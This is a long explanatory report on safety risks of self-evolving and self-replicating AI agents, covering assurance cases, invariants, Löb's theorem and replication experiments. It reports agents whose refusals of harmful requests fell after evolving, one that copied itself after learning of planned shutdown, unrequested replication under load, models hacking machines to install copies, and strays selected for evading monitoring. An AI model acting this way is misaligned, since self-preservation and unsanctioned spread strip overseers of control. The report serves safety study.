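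The models were Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.6 Luna. For every model and every kind of update, the evolved agents had safety failures that the twins did not, and with one exception they also completed more tasks. But the twins' clean record is partly a product of the method. Das and colleagues searched for failures by keeping tests that the twin passed and revising each one up to five times to find versions that the evolved agent failed. The results show that harmless requests can lead to unsafe successors, but not how often this happens.

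That requires tests chosen in advance. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) tests household agents this way, letting them learn from harmless tasks and then giving them a separate set of harmful instructions. Shao and colleagues had already used fixed tests on coding agents. The table shows how often agents carried out harmful coding requests before evolving, after evolving, and after the researchers added a warning to the agents' instructions.

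| What evolved | Before | After | After, with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of strategies from earlier tasks | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow optimised for programming | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

In the first case, the agent had only fixed software bugs for three rounds and summarised what worked. It then refused 54.4% of harmful requests, down from 99.4%. The warning was to treat memories as references, not rules. In the second case, the evolved workflow combined three answers in a way that looked harmless, but it tended to favour the most detailed one, which for a harmful request was often the most harmful. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the percentages may not describe current agents, but *SEABench* shows that the problem persists in newer models.

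Tools can also remain in use after the conditions they suit have changed. One agent wrote a tool that removed names and phone numbers from customer data, then reused it unchanged on medical records, where it left in ages and postcodes that could identify patients. The tool worked as designed in both cases.

Safety can decline gradually or suddenly. When models trained themselves on problems they had generated, their safety scores drifted down over 200 training steps. A simulated customer-service agent behaved steadily for 50 rounds but was much worse by round 60, after it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and inferred that refunds please people. The exact timing is uncertain because each point was tested with only ten questions. But a sudden change like this gives operators no trend to watch, unlike the slow drift in gain that precedes instability in a feedback loop.

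*The Devil Behind Moltbook* (2026) makes the broader claim that agents in a society cut off from outside feedback inevitably drift away from their safety rules, much as disorder increases in an isolated physical system. The analogy is loose, since nothing in physics makes a refusal less orderly than compliance. The refund case also had a specific cause. Even if the claim is right, it applies only to societies that nobody checks from outside.

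### Keeping the evidence current

One way to check from outside is to keep the safety argument up to date. An assurance case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Traditionally, engineers finish it before the system enters service. In 2018 Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues described a dynamic version for self-adaptive software. Engineers write most of the argument in advance but leave gaps for evidence about the configuration in use. Before each reconfiguration, the system verifies the new configuration against its requirements, and the results fill the gaps.

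This suits adaptation because the engineers know in advance what kinds of evidence they will need. Evolution can require an argument that nobody has written. If a warehouse robot acquires a second arm, new measurements of its grip will update the old claim that it does not drop crates. But the old case has no claim about the two arms colliding, so it will not show that evidence about collisions is missing. A person or a trusted program has to look for new hazards before anyone can rely much on the updated case. The faked test records are also a reason to collect the evidence with equipment that the evolving system cannot edit.

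Another approach is to name an invariant, a property that every version must have, and check it at each change. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on small programs that decide whether an action is authorised. The first version checked permission before every action. Language models then edited the program to make it more efficient. A typical edit passed all the tests but stored the result of the check and repeated it only when the user's access token got a new version number.

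After four generations the researchers changed the rules, so that someone further up the chain could withdraw permission without altering the token's version number. Of the 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had optimised, 22 now acted without permission. Every copy of the original program still worked correctly. The optimised programs had not changed at the moment they became unsafe, which means that evidence can lapse even when the version stays the same. (Programs edited by Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended instead to refuse work that was allowed, while those edited by Qwen3 Coder remained correct.)

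Zhang, Wang and colleagues then let evolution continue under different rules. The system chose one program to edit next and one to run, and the two could differ. It could make each choice using old test scores or new tests that covered the changed rules. The table shows how many programs were unsafe at the end of 72 histories, both on the new tests and on separate tests not used for selection.

| Program to edit chosen by | Program to run chosen by | Unsafe on new tests | Unsafe on separate tests |
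|---|---|---|---|
| Old scores | Old scores | 22 | 23 |
| New tests | Old scores | 22 | 23 |
| Old scores | New tests | 0 | 2 |
| New tests | New tests | 0 | 0 |

Checking what runs accounted for nearly all of the difference. In a further experiment using archive and selection code from the Darwin Gödel Machine, 22 of 48 histories stayed on an unsafe program for up to 100 rounds because its old score was higher than that of a correct alternative already in their archives.

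A self-evolving system also needs a safe fallback for when checks fail. Many systems keep the current version when every proposed replacement fails, which is sensible unless the current version has failed too. In 14 cases where the running program and both proposals were unsafe, this policy always left the unsafe program running, while returning to the original program always restored safety. If the rules have changed so much that no stored version passes, the only safe option left is to pause. With full checks, or with a return to a version that passed current tests, evolution still produced correct final programs that cost over 43% less to run, excluding the cost of the tests.

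These were small programs, and the researchers could say exactly which actions were authorised. It's much harder to write an invariant for "treats customers fairly", and a check can miss faults that its tests don't cover.

A third answer is to allow only changes within a range that regulators can, in principle, approve in advance. For example, an agent might be allowed to add tools that read files but not tools that delete them. The narrower the range, the more of the old evidence remains valid, and the closer evolution comes to ordinary adaptation. A range defined by components can still allow large changes in behaviour. Shao's coding agent changed only its memory, yet its refusals of harmful requests fell by almost half. It seems safer to define the range by what the system can do after the change, and to enforce it in code that the system cannot edit.

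### Proving that a successor is trustworthy

The original Gödel machine required a proof because a proof would cover all of a successor's behaviour, whereas tests only sample it. Zhang, Hu and colleagues considered such proofs impossible in practice without restrictive assumptions, because whether a new tool helps depends on the model and the task. In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described an obstacle that would remain even if these practical difficulties were solved.

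Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove, from a fixed set of axioms, that the action is good. It designs a faster successor that uses the same axioms and follows the same policy. The first agent is too slow to work out everything the successor will do. It knows only that the successor will have a proof for each action. To approve the successor in advance, it needs the general principle that if these axioms prove an action is good, then the action is good.

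The axioms cannot prove this principle. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved a theorem about formal systems strong enough to express ordinary arithmetic. If such a system proves "if this system proves P, then P is true", it also proves P. Let P be "emptying the company's bank account is good". If the axioms proved the general principle, they would prove it for this P, and by Löb's theorem they would then prove that emptying the account is good. The same argument works for every other action, so an agent that could vouch for its own standard of proof in this way would have a worthless standard.

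People trust their own arithmetic without proving that it is sound, and designers could likewise add the principle as an extra axiom. But this creates a stronger system, and the new axiom states only that the old system is sound. An agent with the stronger system can approve a successor with the weaker system, but not one as strong as itself. By stacking a hundred such axioms, designers could allow for a hundred generations, each with one axiom fewer than its parent, but the last generation could approve no successor of its own kind. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff looked for ways around this decline and found partial ones with drawbacks.

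Weaker guarantees are still possible. The first agent can check the successor's proof for each action as it comes up, because it then relies on that particular proof and not on the general principle. Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, but the first agent has to stay in service to do it. Engineers can also prove narrower claims about the system around the successor. For instance, a payment limit in ordinary code holds however badly the successor reasons, as long as the successor can't change the code.

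No self-evolving agent described here acts only on proofs, so Löb's theorem doesn't explain any of the failures in the experiments. Its practical lesson is only that a plan in which each generation fully certifies the next by the same standard cannot rest on proof alone.

### One upgrade among three members

A successor can be better at its job and still fail the neighbours that rely on it, like the packing robot that its owner sped up. Suppose a warehouse has three software agents with different owners. A stock agent reports a number of crates. A sales agent promises crates to customers, up to the reported number. A purchasing agent aims to have 70 crates free for new orders. It subtracts the crates that customers have already reserved from the reported number, and if fewer than 70 remain, it buys the difference.

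At first the stock agent reports all 100 crates on the shelves, 30 of which are reserved. The purchasing agent calculates that 70 are free and buys nothing, but the sales agent sees 100 and sometimes promises the reserved crates a second time. After customers complain, the stock agent rewrites its report to leave out reserved crates. It now reports 70, and the overselling stops.

The purchasing agent still subtracts the 30 reserved crates. It calculates that only 40 are free, buys 30 more, and will continue to keep 30 crates too many. In contract terms, the stock agent's new guarantee no longer matches the purchasing agent's assumption. Yet the stock agent passes its own tests, the sales agent does better than before, and the report is still a whole number of crates. The purchasing agent has not changed, so its old test results still look valid. It is in the same position as the programs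 that kept relying on a token's version number.

When a number keeps its name but changes its meaning, programs that use it get no error message. A cruder change would have done less harm. For example, one descendant in the Darwin Gödel Machine replaced the "edit" command in its file tool with a differently named one. A program that relied on the old command would have got an error message, and somebody could have investigated.

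The stock agent could have avoided the problem by keeping the old figure and publishing the new one under another name. Otherwise, its owner could have run the purchasing agent's tests against the new report before releasing it, if the purchasing agent's owner was willing to share them. Repairing the problem afterwards is harder, because both owners may make a repair. The table shows how many free crates the warehouse would have if 30 remain reserved.

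| Stock agent reports | Purchasing agent subtracts reserved crates | Free crates |
|---|---|---|
| All crates (old) | Yes (old) | 70 |
| Free crates (new) | Yes (old) | 100 |
| Free crates (new) | No (new) | 70 |
| All crates (old) | No (new) | 40 |

If the purchasing agent learns to stop subtracting, the problem is fixed. But if the stock agent's owner has meanwhile heard about the surplus and restored the old report, the warehouse ends up 30 crates short, even though each repair is correct on its own. Going back to an earlier version worked for Zhang, Wang and colleagues because each program ran alone against fixed tests. In a group, going back is another change the other agents have to adjust to.

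Three agents with two versions each have eight combinations to test. Ten agents have 1,024, although engineers can skip many of them if they know which agents use one another's outputs. To recover from a bad upgrade, the owners therefore need a record of which versions worked together, as well as a record of good versions for each agent. They also need a way to restore the versions that worked together as a set.

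## Self-replication: copies, errors and growth

When an upgraded agent replaces its old version, the warehouse still has three agents, but when an agent copies itself, there are four, and the copy may make a fifth. Replication therefore undermines the assumption that members are known and fixed. It also makes members more likely to fail together, because copies have the same faults. But it can leave behaviour stable. If a copy is exact, tests of the original are also evidence about the copy, whereas they are often not evidence about a rewritten successor.

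### Von Neumann's scheme

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann worked out what a machine needs in order to build another machine like itself. If the machine builds its offspring from a complete description of itself, the offspring also needs a description so that it can replicate in turn. If the description had to include a description of itself, that inner description would have to include another, and so on without end.

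Von Neumann escaped this regress by having the machine use the description in two ways. The machine has a constructor A, which builds anything from its description, and a copier B, which duplicates a description without interpreting it. A controller C runs them in turn and attaches the new description to the new machine. If d(X) stands for the description of X, then:

A, given d(A + B + C), builds a new A + B + C

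B, given d(A + B + C), makes a second d(A + B + C)

The result is a second complete machine with its own description. The description covers only A, B and C, not itself, because the copier copies it as a string of marks.

The machine can also carry a part D that has nothing to do with replication, such as a gripper, if the description includes it. A mistake in the description of the gripper passes to every later generation, because the copier copies mistakes too. A mistake in the description of the copier usually leaves the offspring unable to replicate. If the constructor makes a mistake while building a gripper, only that offspring has a bad gripper, because its description is still correct.

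For a language-model agent, the description is the set of files containing the model's weights, the surrounding program, the instructions and any notes. Any computer can copy these files. The constructor is whatever installs them on another machine and gets them running, and AI models have been much less successful at this than at copying.

### Copying, starting and sustaining

A backup of an agent's files does nothing until a machine runs them. A new instance exists once the files are running and the agent answers requests. This counts as replication only if the new instance can make further instances, and the lineage will last only if instances keep running long enough to do so.

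Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, counted a replication as successful only if the copy worked like the original and kept running without depending on it. They chose models whose weights anyone can download. Copies of an agent that calls a company's hosted model are more fragile, because they all stop working if the company switches that model off.

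Some of the models in this study confused the stages. In three of ten trials, a system based on Llama 3.1 lacked the knowledge to replicate. In one case it did not take into account that a working copy needs a running language model. It also sometimes started a dummy server in place of the model, producing what looked like an instance but could not reason.

### How exact the copies must be

In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen asked how accurately a molecule must copy itself for its design to survive. His answer applies to any replicator. Suppose a design has L parts, and each part has a chance u of going wrong whenever the design is copied. The chance of a perfect copy is

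(1 − u)^L ≈ e^(−uL)

Suppose also that the original produces s copies for every one that a faulty variant produces. Only s × e^(−uL) of those copies are perfect. If this number is below one, the variants increase faster than the original and eventually crowd it out. The original therefore persists only if

u < ln(s) / L

For a design of 10,000 parts that out-reproduces its variants by a factor of two, the limit is 0.693 / 10,000, or about 0.00007. At that error rate half the copies are faulty, which exactly cancels the twofold advantage. At an error rate of 0.0001 only 37% of copies are perfect, and the original disappears although it is the best replicator in the population. A larger advantage helps surprisingly little, since a factor of ten raises the limit only to about 0.00023. (The formula assumes a large population in which all variants reproduce equally well and no error ever restores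 the original.)

Software files have many more than 10,000 parts. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could install a set of weights of about 119 gigabytes on another machine. If every bit counts as a part and s is again two, the limit is about one error in 1.4 trillion bits. This limit is stricter than necessary, because one wrong bit in a model's weights usually makes little difference.

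Computers can meet even this limit because they can check a copy before using it. A checksum is a short number calculated from a whole file. If the checksums of the original and the copy differ, the computer discards the copy and tries again. With a good checksum, the chance of missing accidental damage is negligible, so errors don't accumulate over generations as they would in Eigen's molecules.

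Copies of an agent can still differ for other reasons. An agent may edit its program before copying it. Each copy also writes its own notes once it is running and may pass them on to its own copies. The coding agent whose refusals of harmful requests fell by almost half after it summarised its earlier work would pass this change on to every copy that received the summaries. In Eigen's model, a molecule cannot pass on what happened to it during its life.

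Context can change behaviour even when the files are identical. Air and colleagues ran one Qwen model against a series of targets. It refused the task in 62% of runs against the first target, in none against the second and in 78% against the later ones. The weights were the same throughout, but the targets differed and the instructions may have too. A checksum of the weights would not have detected the change in behaviour, and a checksum of the notes is of limited use because notes are supposed to change. Eigen's formula has no natural value of u for such changes, since an agent may make them deliberately and some will be improvements.

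### Spare members and fast repair

Replication can make a group more dependable, most directly by shortening repairs. Availability is the average running time between failures divided by the sum of that time and the average repair time. If an agent fails once every 100 hours and a technician needs five hours to restore it, it is available about 95% of the time. If another agent can start a replacement in three minutes, availability rises to 99.95%, although the agent fails just as often. Copies at a second site also protect the service against a fire or a power cut at the first.

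Replacing a failed AI with a copy works for failures that a fresh start fixes. If a faulty instruction caused the failure, the replacement has the same instruction and will fail again when the same situation arises. An exact copy also adds little to a vote, because it tends to err whenever its ancestor does.

### The Morris worm and exhausted resources

On the evening of 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a self-copying program from a computer at MIT. It spread to VAX and Sun computers running versions of Berkeley Unix. The number of copies caused the harm, as the program destroyed no files.

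A new copy of Morris's program normally checked whether its computer already had one and stopped if it did. Administrators could have defeated the program by faking a copy, so Morris had it ignore the result one time in seven. Computers therefore accumulated copies until they had little capacity left for anything else. In dependability terms, the computers became unavailable, even though each copy ran much as Morris had written it.

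Even at a rate of one in seven, the number of copies could grow quickly because every extra copy sent out copies of its own. Suppose every computer already had a copy, and each copy sent out one more every minute. If one arrival in seven stayed, the number of copies would double about every five minutes. At one in 700, it would double about every eight hours, which would have given administrators more time but would not have stopped the growth. A fixed limit on copies per computer would have stopped it, much as a price ceiling would have stopped the booksellers' prices from rising.

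The same feedback can arise in a well-meant design. An agent that runs an overloaded service might start a copy of itself to help. If the service is short of computing power, the copy worsens the shortage, which gives the agent a reason to start another. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes tests of roughly this situation. Agents run realistic services on a computer cluster, without being asked to replicate, to see whether heavy load or scarce resources prompts them to do so.

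### One voter with many names

Copying also makes it hard to know how many members a group has. In *The Sybil Attack*, Douceur (2002) considered computer networks that rely on redundancy for protection, for example by storing a file on several machines or asking several for an answer. If one faulty participant can appear under many identities, it can control a large share of the network, and the redundancy no longer protects it.

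For example, nine honest members outvote one dishonest member by nine to one, but if the dishonest member registers nine more identities, it wins by ten to nine. Extra identities can also defeat the guarantees for arbitrary faults. A group of ten can tolerate three faulty members, so one participant who holds four of the ten identities exceeds that limit alone.

Douceur discusses using a trusted agency to certify identities, and shows that without some central authority, one participant can always pose as many except under extreme and unrealistic assumptions. One such assumption is that all participants have about the same resources. A group could ask every identity to solve a hard puzzle to prove that each has its own computer, but a participant with ten times the usual computing power could answer for ten identities. Participants would also have to coordinate the tests so that they happen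 at the same time, because otherwise someone could use the same computer for one test after another.

An agency could correctly certify ten copies of a self-replicating agent as ten instances if they run on separate machines, pass every puzzle and give their names honestly. But their votes would be far from independent. To decide how much weight to give those votes, the group needs to know which instances share an ancestor, a model or a set of instructions.

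An operator also cannot always find copies by looking for things that resemble the original. In the experiments by Air and colleagues, replicas of the same model differed in their file locations, start-up scripts and configuration formats. An inventory based on these details would miss some copies.

### The Fudan trials and RepliBench

Pan and colleagues, at Fudan University in Shanghai, told two systems to replicate themselves and then did not intervene. The system based on Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in nine of ten trials, and the one based on Llama 3.1-70B in five. Neither refused in any trial. In one failed trial, a system identified a possible conflict between two programs and shut down the server running its own model. In another test, a system made a copy and told the copy to replicate, which it did, though the researchers had instructed the system to continue the chain.

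In a later, larger study, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), Pan, Dai and colleagues tested 32 systems ten times each, and 11 replicated at least once. The smallest successful model had 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a personal computer. The success rate rose from 10% at that size to 70% for a model with 123 billion parameters.

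Both studies gave the systems access to the target machine and the necessary files. An ordinary installation script can also copy a system under those conditions, so the results mainly show that these models could work out and carry out an installation without step-by-step help. This is still a real ability, which OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reported their models largely lacked. However, the results don't show how a system would obtain the machine.

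The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) breaks self-replication into parts with a set of 20 tests called RepliBench. The tests cover obtaining weights, obtaining computing power, installing a copy and keeping it running. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks 11 of them over time. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models succeeded more than 60% of the time by summer 2025. The leading models did best at simplified versions of early steps, such as obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to install copies and keep access to the machines.

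A model that averages 60% on separate tests can have a much lower chance of replicating, because replication requires every stage to succeed. If four stages each succeeded 60% of the time, independently, all four would succeed only about 13% of the time. The chance would be lower still if the same average came from strong early stages and weak later ones. AISI noted that the tests simplify the real actions, and judged that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. Newer models have since made that judgement less certain.

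### The experiments of 2026

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research required their agents to break into a deliberately vulnerable machine before installing a copy on it. The Fudan trials did not include a break-in. The table gives the share of runs that reached each stage, excluding runs in which the model refused.

| Model | Gained full control | Copied the weights | Produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
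| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 100% | 22% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 100% | 86% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 97% | 97% | 81% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 64% | 19% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 58% | 56% | 33% |

Copying a model's weights is far from enough to start a working instance. Opus 4.5 copied the weights in 86% of runs but produced a working copy in only 16%. GPT-5.4 produced a working copy in 33% of runs, or 15% if refusals count as failures.

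The Qwen models copied themselves, but the Claude and GPT models could not copy their own weights and installed Qwen3.5-122B instead, so their results are not strictly self-replication. When Opus 4.6 succeeded, it therefore left behind an agent that succeeded 19% of the time on the same task, and the lineage lost much of its ability in one generation.

Copies could also make further copies. When Air and colleagues started Qwen3.5-122B from machines that earlier agents had set up, it produced a working copy in 9% of runs against a second target and 6% against later ones. These rates don't show that the copies were getting worse, because they gained control of their targets more often than the first agent had, although they completed the installation less often. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B passed through three further machines in less than three hours, with no human help after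 the first instruction, before the researchers stopped it. The chain covered three continents. Because this was a single chain, it shows that the process can work but not how reliably.

Each target had one easily exploited weakness and none of the defences a company would normally add. The researchers also told the agent which machine to attack. Every target had graphics processors (GPUs) powerful enough to run the model, which few machines on the internet have. Air and colleagues think that finding suitable, vulnerable machines is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory.

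Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, tested self-replication in a setting more like a company's network. In each of 15 week-long runs, they released an agent in an isolated network of 33 machines, including Linux servers, Windows computers and small internet-connected devices. On average, the agent gained elevated access to 23.1 machines and placed copies on 20.4, or 61.8% of the network. Copies made further copies for five generations on average and seven at most.

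The agent also exploited three weaknesses that became public after its model's training ended, because it could read the published warnings. A traditional worm carries a fixed set of attacks, so a test of one copy shows much of what the others can do. This agent's copies could gain abilities from what they read, even if they all had the same weights.

The researchers had planted weaknesses throughout the network, so 61.8% is not an estimate for a real company. The 20.4 copies also include some on machines that lack a suitable GPU and so cannot run the model. These copies depend on a copy elsewhere for their reasoning, and some would not count under the Fudan standard, which requires a replica to survive without the original. Switching off one machine with a GPU could also disable several copies at once, which is a common-cause failure.

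In October 2026 Anthropic reported self-replication experiments on cheap internet-connected devices, such as smart ovens and Android TV boxes, which tend to have weak security. According to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could complete many of the steps but struggled to complete the whole sequence. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed it in simplified tests, from which Anthropic had removed some security steps. Financial Express' *Anthropic warns small AI models may soon self-replicate on smart home devices* adds that a model with nine billion parameters ran on eight of nine types of hardware, and that Anthropic knew of no fully autonomous replicator.

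If small models keep improving at their past rate, Anthropic expects them to be able to replicate autonomously by the end of 2026, and versions that carry their own weights to follow soon after. This forecast extrapolates from simplified tests. The hardware result seems firmer, because it weakens the argument that a shortage of machines with large GPUs will keep replication rare.

### Costs, detection and willingness

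To last, a copy also needs someone to pay for its computing. Air and colleagues estimate that renting a machine for the smaller Qwen models costs $1 to $2 an hour, or about $700 to $1,400 a month for each copy. An agent that rents honestly needs an income and often has to pass an identity check. Guan and colleagues point out that stolen computing costs the attacker nothing, but the machine's owner pays for it and may notice that an expensive machine is busy.

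How soon the owner would notice is uncertain. Air and colleagues compare the 30 to 60 minutes that a replication takes with the median of ten days that companies take to detect an intrusion. That median probably reflects intruders who tried to stay hidden. An agent that moves 119 gigabytes and occupies several GPUs is conspicuous on a network where such activity is unusual, but companies that run AI models routinely move files of this size. Neither 2026 experiment included defenders who were trying to remove the copies, so the results give little evidence of how long a lineage would last against them.

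These results show ability more than willingness, since nearly all the agents replicated because researchers told them to, and AISI found no evidence of models attempting it spontaneously. The Fudan group, however, reports cases in which a system working on another task learned that people intended to shut it down and copied itself elsewhere without being told to. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) tested more than 20 agents under realistic working pressures, and Air and colleagues report that over half of the models in that study attempted to replicate when they had access to a cluster. Some of this may have been reasonable, since adding instances is a normal response to heavy load, but an operator who did not expect the extra instances would still have miscounted the group's members.

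Cost and access hinder replication least where the most capable models run. Matthew Gray of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute told TechCrunch that unauthorised replication may be more likely in an environment already built to run powerful models, according to *Mungesa e qasjes së qëndrueshme në serverë pengon agjentët e IA-së*, an article on the Albanian news site Albeu. Inside an AI company, an agent might not need a way to pay or proof of identity to start another copy.

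## Why individually safe members can make an unsafe population

In the November 2026 preprint *Evolutionary AI Control*, Cadotte proves that agents can pass every individual safety check and still give rise to a population that breaks a collective safety limit. An operator who cannot prevent every copy therefore cannot rely on tests of single agents to show that the population is safe, even if each agent rarely misbehaves and every unauthorised line of copies dies out. Four small calculations with invented numbers show how this can happen.

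### Stray copies that keep arriving

Suppose a company has 100 agents that are allowed to copy themselves, and their number grows by 10% a generation. In each generation, every agent also has a 1% chance of producing a stray, a copy that runs where it has no permission to run. The company's monitoring removes strays fast enough that each leaves only 0.5 successors on average.

Every line of strays therefore dies out. The chance that a given line still has any members after ten generations is at most 0.5^10, or about one in a thousand. An average line produces two strays in total. An evaluator who followed any one line would conclude that the monitoring works.

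But the authorised agents keep supplying new strays. If A is the number of authorised agents and S the number of strays, then on average

Sₙ₊₁ = 0.5 × Sₙ + 0.01 × Aₙ, where Aₙ = 100 × 1.1ⁿ

Starting with no strays, this gives

Sₙ = (1.1ⁿ − 0.5ⁿ) / 0.6

By generation 50 there are about 196 strays, and their number is growing by 10% a generation, just like the authorised population. Faster removal has a limited effect, because even if strays left no successors, there would still be about 107 of them in generation 50, all newly made. Holding the authorised population at 100 would work much better, because the number of strays would then level off at about two.

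So a population can be unsafe even if every bad line in it dies out. Adding up the separate chances of failure at each step gives an upper limit on a chain's chance of failing, but that limit is also reassuring only while the number of steps stays fixed. Here the corresponding sum rises from one new stray a generation to about 117, although no agent has become worse.

### Lines that shrink alone and grow together

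Now suppose there are two kinds of stray. Finders are good at locating idle machines but bad at installing themselves, while installers have the opposite problem. Either kind alone keeps only 80% of its number from one generation to the next. When both are present, each member of one kind helps to add 0.3 members of the other:

Findersₙ₊₁ = 0.8 × Findersₙ + 0.3 × Installersₙ

Installersₙ₊₁ = 0.8 × Installersₙ + 0.3 × Findersₙ

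On their own, a hundred finders or a hundred installers shrink to about 11 in ten generations. When the two groups are together, each has 80 + 30 = 110 members after one generation and about 259 after ten.

This example breaks the rule that members which pass their tests separately can safely run together. The small-gain rule, which requires the product of the two kinds' gains to be below one, would have given the right answer. Adding one finder per generation eventually raises the number of finders by five, because 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5. Each member also adds 0.3 of the other kind, so each kind reacts to the other with a gain of 0.3 × 5 = 1.5, and the product of the two gains is 2.25. If each member added fewer than 0.2 of the other kind, the product would be below one and both kinds would die out. However, no test of finders alone can measure the 0.3, and an operator who doesn't know that installers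 exist has no reason to look for it.

### Two safe settings used in turn

A company runs agents at an eastern and a western site and switches between two rules. Under both rules, half the agents at each site shut down at every step. Under the day rule, each western agent also starts two agents in the east. Under the night rule, each eastern agent starts two in the west. Matrices that act on the pair (East, West) express this compactly:

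Day = [[0.5, 2], [0, 0.5]]

Night = [[0.5, 0], [2, 0.5]]

The first row of each matrix gives the number of eastern agents at the next step, and the second row gives the number of western agents. If the night rule is always in force, 100 eastern agents become a total of 250 agents, then 225, then about 163, and only about four remain after ten steps. The population dies out because nearly all the agents end up in the west, where the night rule prevents them from starting new agents. The day rule has the same effect with east and west swapped. The result is very different if the company alternates the rules.

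| Step | Rule | East | West | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 1 | Night | 50 | 200 | 250 |
| 2 | Day | 425 | 100 | 525 |
| 3 | Night | 213 | 900 | 1,113 |
| 4 | Day | 1,906 | 450 | 2,356 |

In the long run, the population grows by a factor of (4.5 + √20) / 2 ≈ 4.49 every two steps. This factor is the largest eigenvalue of the product of the two matrices. Each switch comes just after the agents have gathered at the site where the next rule lets them multiply.

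So approving each configuration separately is not enough. If the requirement were that the population eventually dies out, a dynamic assurance case, which checks every new configuration before a switch, would approve both rules each time. A stricter requirement, that the total must fall at every step, would have worked. Both rules would meet it if each agent started fewer than 0.5 others instead of two, and then no order of switching could make the population grow.

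### A fault that spreads although no agent changes

In the last calculation, 99% of agents fail on 0.1% of their tasks. The other 1% are a variant that skips a slow check. They fail on 5% of tasks, but because they finish sooner they leave 1.2 copies per generation, compared with 1.0 for the rest. All copies are exact. If p is the variant's share of the population after n generations, then

p / (1 − p) = (0.01 / 0.99) × 1.2ⁿ

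| Generation | Variant's share | Average fault rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.15% |
| 10 | 6% | 0.39% |
| 20 | 28% | 1.5% |
| 30 | 71% | 3.6% |

The average fault rate has risen about 24-fold, yet every agent behaves exactly as its ancestor did. A group's measured failure rate can therefore become invalid even when no member's behaviour changes. Testing more agents at the start might not have helped, since a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none of the variant.

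Biologists describe this kind of change with the Price equation, which Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, takes as a starting point. In words:

change in a trait's average = covariance of the trait with relative reproductive success + average change between parent and offspring

The copies here are exact, so the second term is zero and the whole increase comes from the first term. That term adds only about 0.01 percentage points to the fault rate in the first generation, but more than 0.2 points a generation by the time the variant makes up half the population. An operator who watches the average fault rate would therefore see almost no change for a long time.

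The calculation ignores chance. If the number of copies each agent leaves follows a Poisson distribution, the line of a single variant agent dies out about 69% of the time despite its advantage. With ten such agents at the start, all ten lines die out only about 2% of the time.

### The argument that selection favours unwanted traits

The fourth calculation assumed that the faulty variant would be the one to spread. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that something like this should be expected in general. The argument can be set out as follows:

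1. AI systems differ from one another.
2. Later systems resemble the earlier ones from which they come.
3. Some kinds of system leave more successors than others, because of how they differ.
4. Some traits that help a system to spread are traits its developers do not want.
5. So unwanted traits will tend to become more common, unless something counteracts them.

The first three premises are the conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out for natural selection, and none of them requires genes. The premise of variation is plausible because companies, armies and private users want different things from an AI and adapt it accordingly. Hendrycks adds that varied groups often make better decisions than uniform ones, which gives people a reason to keep the variety.

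The second premise requires only that later systems resemble earlier ones, so it can hold even if no system ever copies itself. Hendrycks points out that developers who train a new model from scratch still reuse architectures, data and training environments that worked before, and that one company can imitate another's product. Microsoft, for example, replaced Internet Explorer with Edge, which now uses the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome.

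Unequal reproduction is also plausible, since people copy products that sell. But it doesn't guarantee that reproductive success will keep rising when systems design their own successors. Biological mutations are small and mostly random, whereas an AI may design a successor that has little in common with itself. Harris models this as a branching tree of programs that never returns to an earlier point, and shows that average success can sink towards zero, for example if each program designs a slightly worse one. Long-run success depends on how well a program's descendants design their own descendants. However, success converges on the highest level within reach if that level is finite and every program has some minimum chance of starting a line of descendants just like itself.

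Most of the disagreement concerns the fourth premise. Hendrycks compares an AI instructed never to break the law with one instructed not to get caught. The second has all the first's options and a few more, so it will sometimes do better, and firms under competitive pressure may prefer it. Similarly, a system can win users by being useful or by merely appearing useful. Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it spreads a system's own information at the expense of others. This does not require intention. The liver fluke, a parasite, spreads without intending to by making ants climb blades of grass, where grazing animals eat them.

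In April 2026, evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and AI researcher Luc Steels added two more reasons in a paper on "evolvable AI", their term for AI systems that can undergo Darwinian evolution. According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they warn that any imperfect control over reproduction selects most strongly for the ability to escape it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. This effect can be much faster than the one in the fourth calculation. Suppose monitoring removes 90% of ordinary strays in each generation but only 50% of a stealthier kind, and both kinds copy themselves equally often. The ratio of stealthier to ordinary strays then grows fivefold every generation. If the stealthier kind starts as one stray in a thousand, it makes up about three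 quarters of the strays after five generations. It also keeps growing if each survivor makes just over two copies, while the ordinary kind needs more than ten.

The other reason is that AI developers select for intelligence, which may make a system better at deceiving people. Farmers, by contrast, have bred animals for milk, meat or coat, which have little to do with whether the farmer can keep control of the herd. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry conclude that the danger could arrive well before AI matches human intelligence, since even the rabies virus manipulates the behaviour of mammals.

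### Parasites among copying programs

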